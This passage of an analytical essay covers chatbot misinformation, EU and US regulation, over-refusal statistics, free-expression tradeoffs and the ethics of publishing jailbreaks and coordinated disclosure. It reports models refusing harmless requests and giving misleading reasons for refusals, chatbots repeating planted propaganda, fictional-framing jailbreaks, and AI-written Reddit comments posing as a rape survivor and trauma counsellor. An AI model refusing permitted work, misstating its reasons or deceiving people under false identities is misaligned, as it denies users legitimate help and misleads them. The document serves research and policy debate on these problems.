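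The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The code defines harmful manipulation, roughly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

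A propagandist who uses a chatbot to argue with thousands of voters fits this definition well. The tea merchant, with a few dozen pages and a small market, probably doesn't. Planted propaganda is harder to classify. It can reach a large population, and somebody intends to distort their beliefs, but the model is repeating a bad source rather than being especially persuasive. If regulators test only how well a model persuades, they could miss how easily outsiders can make it repeat falsehoods. A fine goes to public funds, so a patient who has had a stroke would still have to sue for compensation.

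### What users and deceived readers owe

Honest users have duties too, but these are hard to state fairly. Germani and Spitale include checking original sources among their principles for users. They accept, though, that people who know little about a subject, or about how chatbots find information, may be unable to tell whether their checks have worked. They think more of the burden should then fall on the system's design, for instance on making sources easy to inspect. So a company can't defend itself by printing "check important information" under an answer if it has made checking nearly impossible.

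A user's responsibility also depends on what they are about to do. A patient who is only curious about birch-leaf tea needn't check anything, but one who is about to stop taking tablets should ask a pharmacist first, which takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI. This is mostly a matter of prudence, though the patient may owe it to people who depend on them. A nurse who gives the same advice to others has a stricter duty, because the nurse is trained to check it and the others will trust it.

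If Blomberg is right to reject the pie model, a patient's carelessness doesn't make the merchant or the developer any less to blame. Compensation, however, does get divided, because the cost of a stroke is a limited sum and courts in many countries reduce what a victim receives if the victim was partly at fault. A careless patient could therefore get less money from the company even though the company behaved no better.

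Readers who pass on a falsehood have a duty to correct it once they find out it is false. Someone may have done nothing wrong by sending the merchant's article to a sister with high blood pressure. But if they then learn that the trial never took place, they should call her that day, because she may have stopped taking her tablets.

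## What safeguards cost in knowledge and free expression

A company that may have to pay for its chatbot's false answers has a reason to make the chatbot refuse more often. Some of those refusals will stop the tea merchant, but others will stop a novelist, or a nurse writing a leaflet about health myths. If we count only the harm that refusals prevent, every extra refusal looks like a gain.

### Mill's case for hearing false opinions

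In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for letting people express opinions that nearly everyone rejects:

1. The opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes that they can't be wrong.
2. Even if it is mostly false, it may contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.
3. Even if the prevailing opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
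4. In time they may forget what it means, so that it no longer affects how they live.

Mill argued that we can rely on a belief only because other people have had every chance to refute it, and that if we forbid them to try, we lose our reason for relying on it. He was answering the objection that governments already impose taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and so should be able to suppress dangerous errors on the same basis. Suppressing an opinion as harmful rather than false does not avoid the problem, since people can also dispute whether it is harmful.

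Little of this protects the merchant's article about an invented trial. Nobody has to be infallible to refuse it, because the merchant already knows the trial never took place. An article arguing that birch-leaf tea deserves a trial has a stronger claim to protection, because the merchant might be right.

A refusal also leaves the merchant free to write the article by hand. But Mill thought suppressing an opinion did the most harm to people who disagree with it, because they lose the chance to correct their own view or understand it better. A doctor who wants to know why patients believe in the tea is worse off if the chatbot won't explain.

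Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who sincerely believe them, and a chatbot probably believes nothing. But he thought that where no real opponents exist, we should imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Chatbots can do this easily. Mill feared the suppression of half the truth more than open conflict between its parts, so his argument is a weaker defence of a chatbot that argues for one side in private, where no opponent hears the claims and the reader can't check them all.

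*On Liberty* also inspired *MillStone* (2025), which tests whether nine leading language models change their stance on debatable issues when given arguments. Mill would approve of open-mindedness, but a model that changes its stance too readily is also easier to sway with a page planted by an attacker.

### Whose freedom a refusal limits

In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) considers whether the right to free speech belongs to models, developers or users. Models are the least likely holders because rights protect interests and, on a popular view, models have none. Brown notes, however, that philosophers remain uncertain whether AI can be conscious.

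Developers have a better claim to free speech, at least in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show. A company arguably makes the same kind of choice when it decides what its chatbot won't write, so a government that forced the company to loosen those limits could be interfering with its speech.

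Users can claim a right to receive information. When the US government refused a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, the Supreme Court acknowledged that this limited the rights of people who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies similar reasoning to chatbots. However, as Brown explains, the same right could justify regulation. If citizens need good information, the state may have to leave chatbots alone so that they can compete, or it may have to stop them from spreading falsehoods. Both the doctor who gets a refusal and the patient who gets a poisoned answer can appeal to this right.

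### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal in 21 models with downloadable parameters, as well as how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. The table shows results for four of the models on one set of test questions.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
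|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, refusal rates had almost no correlation with rates of unsafe answers. Airavata refused often but still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen did well on both measures. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. These models are older and mostly much smaller than the leading ones, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a given model stricter.

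A sensitive word seems to trigger many of the refusals. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory. A related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A safeguard against hatred of a group can evidently make a chatbot less useful to members of that group.

Newer models refuse fewer harmless requests on familiar tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten sets of questions to six models and describes the classic over-refusal tests as leaving little room for improvement. This may partly reflect developers' familiarity with those tests. Models that take audio input still often refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of requests that only seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

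Political controversy is harder to test because people disagree about what a chatbot should write. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. Some asked for the arguments behind a view, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting it. The models accepted between 53% (Alibaba's Qwen) and 100% (Grok 4) of the prompts. Since a smaller test in February 2024, Anthropic's rate had risen from 36% to 73% and Google's from 46% to 91%.

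The next table shows these results alongside the number of false health texts that the same companies' chatbots wrote for Modi and colleagues in November 2025.

| Company | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | False health texts, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Google | 100% | 85% | 58 |
| Meta | 100% | 93% | 66 |
| xAI | 100% | 100% | 54 |

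The two companies whose chatbots wrote no health falsehoods were also the most reluctant to write controversial posts. This suggests a tradeoff between safety and free expression, but five companies are too few to establish one, and three of them had different models in the two tests. In the test of controversial posts, all five models supplied every argument that users asked for. The American companies' refusals there denied people help with expressing a view, but not knowledge of the arguments for it.

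### Novelists, fact-checkers, health educators and researchers

These tests sort refusals by subject, not by the user's job, so they can't show which professions lose most. Fact-checkers are probably badly affected, because they have to type false claims to trace them, and a filter for known falsehoods will react to them just as it reacts to propagandists. A health educator who wants a misleading article for a class has the same problem. A novelist can often get round a refusal by explaining the scene, though this takes time and may look like a jailbreak. Researchers can need help urgently, as the Hugging Face staff did when Opus refused to help them after a break-in.

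A company could exempt certain professions. The Future of Free Speech found that none of the companies' rules on hate speech clearly exempted journalists, although Google said it might make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. If a company took users at their word, any propagandist could get the exemption by claiming to be a reporter, but requiring a press card would exclude freelancers and journalists whose governments won't give them one.

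### Who decides what a chatbot may not claim

At present, companies mostly decide what their chatbots may say, and their rules are vague. Seven of the eight companies that The Future of Free Speech examined had rules against disinformation, but OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba didn't define the term, and no company fully explained what harm its rules were meant to prevent. International human rights law is stricter with governments, which can't restrict information simply because it is false. The restriction has to protect something, such as public health or another person's reputation.

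How much authority a company needs depends on the claim. The claim that vaccines cause autism is about as clearly false as any. Researchers have had every chance to confirm it and have failed, so even by Mill's standard a company may treat it as false. Its chatbot can say so plainly and refuse to write an article that presents the claim as fact. But it should still tell a worried parent where the claim came from and why researchers rejected it. Mill warned that a truth nobody discusses becomes "a dead dogma", and a parent who knows only that the subject is forbidden may believe the first clever argument that vaccines cause autism.

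Expert advice is less reliable when the evidence is new. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A chatbot that refused to contradict the organisation would not have helped people who wanted to argue, correctly, for better ventilation. It could instead have given the official advice with its date and added that some specialists disagreed, which would have remained accurate after the advice changed.

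The origin of the virus is still in dispute. The Future of Free Speech thinks a chatbot can reasonably answer a question about a laboratory leak with the most reliable information available, but that the company needs a specific justification if the chatbot refuses to write a post arguing that there was a leak.

Territorial claims in wartime raise questions of fact, such as whether Russian troops hold a village, and questions of law and politics, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia. The facts may change overnight, and both armies have reasons to misreport them. On Crimea's status, Russia disagrees with most other governments. A chatbot can report who controls a place, who says so and which claim most states recognise, and still set out the opposing argument. If companies let governments decide how chatbots answer, the answer would depend on the government. In The Future of Free Speech's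 test, only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen massacre.

### Governments that steer the answers

The US government is also trying to influence what chatbots say. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The policy would treat secret ideological distortion of factual answers as a deceptive practice. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says Colorado's AI law apparently coerces companies into serving the state's ideological aims.

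Consumer law could sensibly forbid a company from taking a merchant's money to secretly recommend tea. It is riskier to let officials decide which political answers are distorted, because many of those answers will be about the government they work for. The advocacy group Free Press objects on these grounds in *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), which calls the FTC's proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Calvert adds in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

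Calvert thinks there is better evidence for a different problem, which is that chatbots are less willing to criticise governments that restrict criticism. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), says the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. According to Calvert, they refused 45% of requests about China. The requests came from Australia, where the flyers would have been legal. An exile in Brisbane who wants to protest against the Saudi government may therefore get less help than a neighbour protesting against the British one.

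The models also gave misleading reasons for refusing. Some cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, and then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board says the overall effect may be "censorship-by-proxy", but its test used few prompts and couldn't establish the cause. Companies may have given in to pressure, or the models may have absorbed the pattern from their training data.

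Governments can influence chatbots' training data without contacting an AI company. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated media in public training data, ran training experiments and tested commercial models. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and that the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries. When a state silences its independent newspapers, it also changes the data that future models are trained on.

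### What alarm can do

Fear of misinformation can strengthen the case for this kind of control. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites studies suggesting that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people more sceptical of credible reporting and increase support for repressive policies. A government that wants to silence critics can then present its law as protection against foreign disinformation.

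Propagandists can also benefit from alarm. In a Russian campaign called Operation Overload, they flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories, taking time from their other work. Keeping quiet about real attacks would be no better, since companies often fix the problems that auditors publicise. People who report these attacks can avoid some of the damage by saying how often the attacks succeed and on what kind of question.

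### Responses from mild to strict

The table ranks the main responses roughly by how much they restrict honest users.

| Response | What an honest user loses | What someone has to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for reliable coverage | Nothing | Which subjects lack it | Slow, and the funder may interfere |
| Name the source | Nothing | Who published the claim | Users may ignore it |
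| Rate the source | Little, though new outlets may look suspect | Whether the source is usually reliable | Reliable outlets also make mistakes |
| Correct the claim in the answer | Little | Whether the claim is false | An attacker can delete the correction |
| Exclude a site | Anything true on the site | Whether the site is mostly harmful | The claim appears elsewhere |
| Refuse the request | The text or information | What the request is for | An attacker can reword it or switch models |
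| Ban the account | The whole service | Who is behind the account | An attacker can open another |

Paying for coverage of neglected subjects restricts nobody, but the study of state media suggests that it matters who controls the money. A government that funds such coverage could fill a data void with its own propaganda. Independent editors would reduce that risk.

A chatbot can sometimes counter a false story without blocking anything, even when it has very little coverage to draw on. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed that he had died in a strike on Ukraine. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated the story. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor, and a chatbot that finds this denial can quote it beside the Russian claim.

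*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that some search engines already warn users, though inconsistently, when reliable results are scarce. Such a warning would help a patient who asks about birch-leaf tea, without anyone having to decide beforehand whether the tea works.

### A test of proportionality

Human rights lawyers judge the proportionality of a restriction on speech by asking whether it achieves a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the loss.

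Excluding propaganda sites is often ineffective. The 191-site exclusion list hardly changed how many answers agreed with false or contested claims. Sadeghi describes a similar result from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated its stories from other unreliable sites. Excluding the merchant's fake medical sites is easier to defend, because users would lose almost nothing of value.

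Refusing to write a flyer about the king of Thailand for someone in Australia is unjustified because a milder measure exists. If the aim is to keep the user safe, the chatbot can write the flyer and warn that distributing it in Thailand is dangerous. Banning the accounts of a scam network is usually justified, since the scammers could misuse almost any answer. The company should still let people appeal, because a mistaken ban harms an honest user far more than a mistaken refusal.

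Refusing to write the merchant's article about an invented trial is a close case, because a filter that blocks the merchant will also block honest users. Adding a disclaimer would be milder than refusing, but the merchant would delete it. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests for texts that contain a false health claim, and 1,000 come from people who plan to deceive somebody. If a filter refuses 90% of the deceivers and 2% of everyone else, it stops 900 deceivers and 19,980 honest users, or about 22 honest users for each deceiver. If two-thirds of the 900 deceivers then get the text from another model, the filter has prevented only 300 texts, with about 67 mistaken refusals for each one.

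These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision depends on how much harm the filter prevents and how many honest users it refuses. It may be reasonable to inconvenience 67 novelists and nurses to prevent an article that could persuade patients to stop taking their tablets, but it would be hard to justify doing so to prevent one more post about a laboratory leak. A filter as indiscriminate as Airavata, which refused about 40% of harmless requests, would turn away about 444 honest users for every deceiver it stopped, and the ratio would be worse if some of those deceivers then succeeded with another model.

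A company can also reduce the harm from each mistaken refusal. OpenAI's "safe completions" method is meant to replace some outright refusals with answers that leave out the dangerous part. A chatbot that won't write the merchant's article could offer to explain how fake trials mislead readers. This would give the nurse most of what the leaflet needs without giving the merchant anything to print.

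## The ethics of testing models and publishing attacks

Most of what we know about attacks on chatbots comes from people who carried them out, such as the academics who asked for false cancer cures and the auditors who got plans for a bombing. Their findings are dual-use, meaning they can help people prevent harm or cause it. A developer who reads that a fictional framing gets past a filter can improve the filter, but someone who wants harmful content can use the same framing to get it.

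### Whether to publish an attack

The usual argument for publication goes like this:

1. Defenders can't protect people against an attack they don't know about.
2. Attackers will find it anyway, so secrecy protects nobody for long.
3. Companies repair weaknesses sooner when the public knows about them.
4. So researchers should publish the attacks they find.

Defenders need to know about attacks, but attackers may use the knowledge faster. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a security company's finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. The figure leaves out flaws that few attackers ever used, so it overstates the danger of a typical announcement. Some papers also teach defenders very little. In *Do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts), computer scientist Javier Rando complains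 that researchers keep publishing new fictional scenarios that work slightly better than the old ones, although everyone knows that role-play can defeat safeguards. Colleagues replied that even small studies bring people into the field and build up knowledge, which is a good reason to do the studies but a weaker reason to publish the prompts.

Whether attackers would find a method anyway depends on how hard it is to find. Anyone can think of asking for a story, but FAR.AI's estimates suggest that a reusable jailbreak for the best-defended models is expensive to find, and a paper that printed one would spare attackers that expense. Anthropic takes this into account in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. A technique gets the top score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.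 Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity on this scale. As with other information hazards, publication also shows attackers which method is worth their time.

There is decent evidence that companies respond to pressure and that private reports can fail. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages AI safety research, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

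Pressure can also lead to a crude response. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported that they had got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same flaws. The company's new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS before the model returned, describes its severity as contested.

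The argument for publishing is strongest for an attack's success rate and the models it works against, and weaker for its exact wording. Other researchers can't check the result without the wording, though, and critics objected to this in NewsGuard's audit of chatbots and Russian propaganda. For false health claims, the balance probably favours openness, because readers of a paper on fictional framing learn which chatbots to distrust, and a merchant making such claims learns almost nothing from it.

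### What eighty papers said about ethics

Lent and colleagues examined whether people who study attacks on language models follow the customs of older security research. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor". They kept 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They read the sections of each paper where authors usually discuss ethics, then searched the rest for words such as "ethic", "malicious" and "disclose".

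Forty-one of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that somebody might misuse the work, which is the survey's nearest measure of attention to reducing harm. Some authors said their work carried no risk, especially those proposing a defence, but one team pointed out that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

No paper reported telling the affected company before publication, though some teams may have done so without mentioning it. In many of the papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or old ones such as Google's BERT, so often nobody urgently needed to know. But the papers on newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues mention a good example outside their sample, a 2024 paper whose team waited to publish until OpenAI had dealt with the weakness.

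Other researchers couldn't get the code for 36% of the papers, sometimes because the link was broken or led to an empty page. Attackers have time to rebuild a method from its description, while defenders are busy with other work. Many of these papers may therefore have helped attackers without being complete enough to help defenders.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and they agree on a date for announcing it. The maker repairs the flaw in the meantime, and the announcement tells users how to protect themselves. Lent and colleagues recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret by never repairing it. If the maker has gone out of business or many companies are affected, the finder can turn to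 a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has arranged repairs and announcements since 1988.

This works less well for models, partly because many of their weaknesses have no patch. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting a few lines, but fixing a model may require expensive retraining. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic blocked one technique in about two weeks, but it also says that making any model fully resistant is "probably impossible", and Rando notes that a small change to an attack often gets past the repair.

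A sensible rule might tie the delay in publication to the particular technique. Once the company has blocked it, or the deadline has passed, the researcher can describe the general weakness without publishing a prompt that still works. Users can act on a warning even if no fix exists. For example, someone who knows that chatbots repeat claims from planted web pages can ask a pharmacist before they stop taking their tablets.

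The same weakness may also affect many companies. A researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed, and may not be allowed to tell the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, but require confidentiality agreements that cover the findings indefinitely. In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, which is meant to send a single report to everyone affected. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can pass reports to the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts review them and arrange disclosure where needed. When FLARE-AI launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

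It may not be clear who the maker is when an attack uses planted pages. Suppose a researcher discovers that the merchant's site has fooled six chatbots. Telling the six companies would help, but telling the web host might help more, since it could remove the page for all of them.

Anthropic's severity scale is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. It gives a jailbreak the lowest rating, "informational", if the jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. That makes sense for hacking, the only subject the scale covers. But the merchant could always have written a false article by hand, so a similar scale for health claims would rate nearly every jailbreak as harmless. A scale for health claims would need to account for how many people the output is likely to reach and what they might do if they believed it.

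### The Menlo Report and stakeholder analysis

Much of this field takes its ethical vocabulary from a document that Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They adapted three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth:

- **Respect for persons:** people take part voluntarily, after learning what the research involves, and researchers also respect those who are affected without being its subjects.
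- **Beneficence:** researchers assess the likely harms and benefits, and try to reduce the harms.
- **Justice:** no group carries an unfair share of the burdens or gets an unfair share of the benefits.
- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers check what the law requires, are open about their methods and answer for what they do.

Which languages researchers test is a matter of justice. English appeared in 97% of the papers in Lent and colleagues' survey, so speakers of other languages got less protection from testing. Publishing an attack in a small language could expose its speakers before anyone repairs the weakness, and Lent and colleagues recommend seeking the community's agreement, though they recognise that waiting for agreement may leave people exposed for longer.

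To apply the principles, researchers list everyone their work could affect. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) for its 2026 security conference, one of the main ones in the field, required a page on ethics with every paper. By default, authors had to name the stakeholders, describe the effects on each, say what they had done to reduce harm, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. Citing earlier studies that used the same method was not enough, and neither was approval by a university ethics board. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that such rules exist because both doing and publishing security research can cause harm that authors may not notice.

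Suppose a team plans to post a false claim about birch-leaf tea on the open web to find out whether chatbots will repeat it. A patient who asks a chatbot about the tea while the page is up could stop taking their tablets, and even one who disbelieves the claim never agreed to be part of a test. The team could reduce the risk by putting the page in a private document store, but it would then learn nothing about how search engines rank the page. Or it could post something harmless on the open web, such as the opening date of a museum that doesn't exist. Even then, an archive might copy the page before the team took it down, and a future model might be trained on the copy.

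The analysis doesn't always produce an answer. Weighing harms against benefits may favour a study that violates somebody's rights, and in that case the 2026 rules called for authors to explain which consideration they followed and why. Researchers who wrote a set of ethical dilemmas for computer security informally polled people on one of them and found opinions split, USENIX reports. For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics page optional but strongly encouraged, and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. This saves some paperwork for routine studies, but the survey suggests that many authors say nothing about ethics unless they have to.

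### Outside testers

Someone who tests whether a chatbot will write a false cancer cure usually breaks the company's terms of use. Like the teacher's lie in the earlier example, this seems a minor wrong that a good purpose can outweigh. The terms also shouldn't determine whether testing is acceptable, because a company that could forbid all testing could control who discovers its failures.

Testers still take a legal risk. Lent and colleagues note that prosecutors are instructed under 2022 US Justice Department guidelines not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that the law itself contains no such exemption. The guidelines also don't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call for better protection. The paper they introduce, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, lists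 the lack of legal protection among the main obstacles to outside testing. One common proposal is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude these from their security programmes.

An attacker could claim to be a tester, so a safe harbour should depend on what people do rather than on their profession. It should protect testers who stop once they have enough evidence, keep the harmful output private and report it promptly, but not someone who publishes a generated article as propaganda, even if they have a university affiliation.

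Companies may have a reason not to want reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note legal scholars' warnings that a written record of a risk could later help a victim prove negligence. Yet Anthropic now runs an open programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. It doesn't pay testers, but lets them inform other companies and publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing. The nature of jailbreaks doesn't seem to prevent a similar programme for false medical claims.

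Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, inform every affected company and set a limited period of secrecy. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional stake in the system, but the proposal would also weaken developers' control over what testers may say. CNAS would give US government agencies a similar role, including the power to authorise publication. That could speed up the response to a dangerous jailbreak, but it would also let officials delay a finding about propaganda when the propaganda suited them.

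### The Reddit experiment

Some researchers study how false or deceptive messages affect people, which puts their subjects at risk. The best-known dispute concerns r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where nearly four million users post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A user whose view has changed gives the commenter a "delta". For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models, without the knowledge of users or moderators. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

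The accounts adopted false identities, many of them convincing, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the reply to them. In their instructions to that model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, apparently to get its help in deceiving them.

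The researchers told the moderators only after they had collected their data, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The researchers said that people had to be unaware of the experiment for it to be realistic, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be before malicious groups used it. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

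A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, which included the forum experiment and three other studies, The Washington Post (2025) reports. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university later promised to investigate and to review its procedures.

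Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, who called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators also called the experiment unnecessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. This is a fair objection, though data from old discussions can't show whether an AI would have persuaded the person who started one.

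*The Menlo Report* sets out the conditions under which an American ethics board may waive consent. They didn't bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful test:

| Condition | The Reddit experiment |
|---|---|
| The risk to subjects is minimal | Doubtful, since some comments used invented accounts of rape and trauma |
| The waiver doesn't harm their rights or welfare | Not met, because users had chosen a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments |
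| The research isn't practicable without the waiver | Partly met, since people who expect AI comments may react differently |
| Subjects learn about it afterwards where appropriate | Partly met, through the moderators |

The researchers' argument from realism deserves some weight, because results from paid surveys may not carry over to ordinary life. But it justifies at most hiding which comments came from an AI, not having an AI pose as a rape survivor. A user who changed their mind because of that story lost their reason for doing so once they learned it was invented.

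After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, which also reduced the benefit to society. The decision denies them a reward for breaking the rules, but it leaves a striking result in circulation without a reviewed paper that would let others check it. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats the reported finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

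### Consent and correction

The conspiracy theory experiments exposed people to worse falsehoods than the Reddit experiment did, but they are easier to defend. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and those a chatbot had misled got a correction before they left. Their consent was presumably incomplete, because telling them in advance that the chatbot might lie would have changed the result. But they knew they were in a study and could leave it, while the Reddit users couldn't withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about.

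The Zurich team could have come closer to this standard by asking forum members to agree to an AI writing some of the replies to their posts over the next few months. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, and the moderators might have refused permission. The researchers would then have had to accept a less realistic study or find another forum.

Correcting the falsehood afterwards can upset people. *The Menlo Report* discusses studies of fraudulent email in which subjects might suffer more from learning that researchers had tricked them than from the trick itself, and says a researcher may seek permission not to tell them. That reasoning can't justify silence after a study that gives people a false belief about the world, because they would go on believing it. A volunteer who has read that birch-leaf tea replaces tablets needs to hear that it doesn't, even if the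 conversation is embarrassing.

Even a conscientious team can't correct everyone who reads its comments on an open forum. It can write to the users who replied to its accounts, but not to those who read without replying, who may still remember what an account posing as a trauma counsellor told them.
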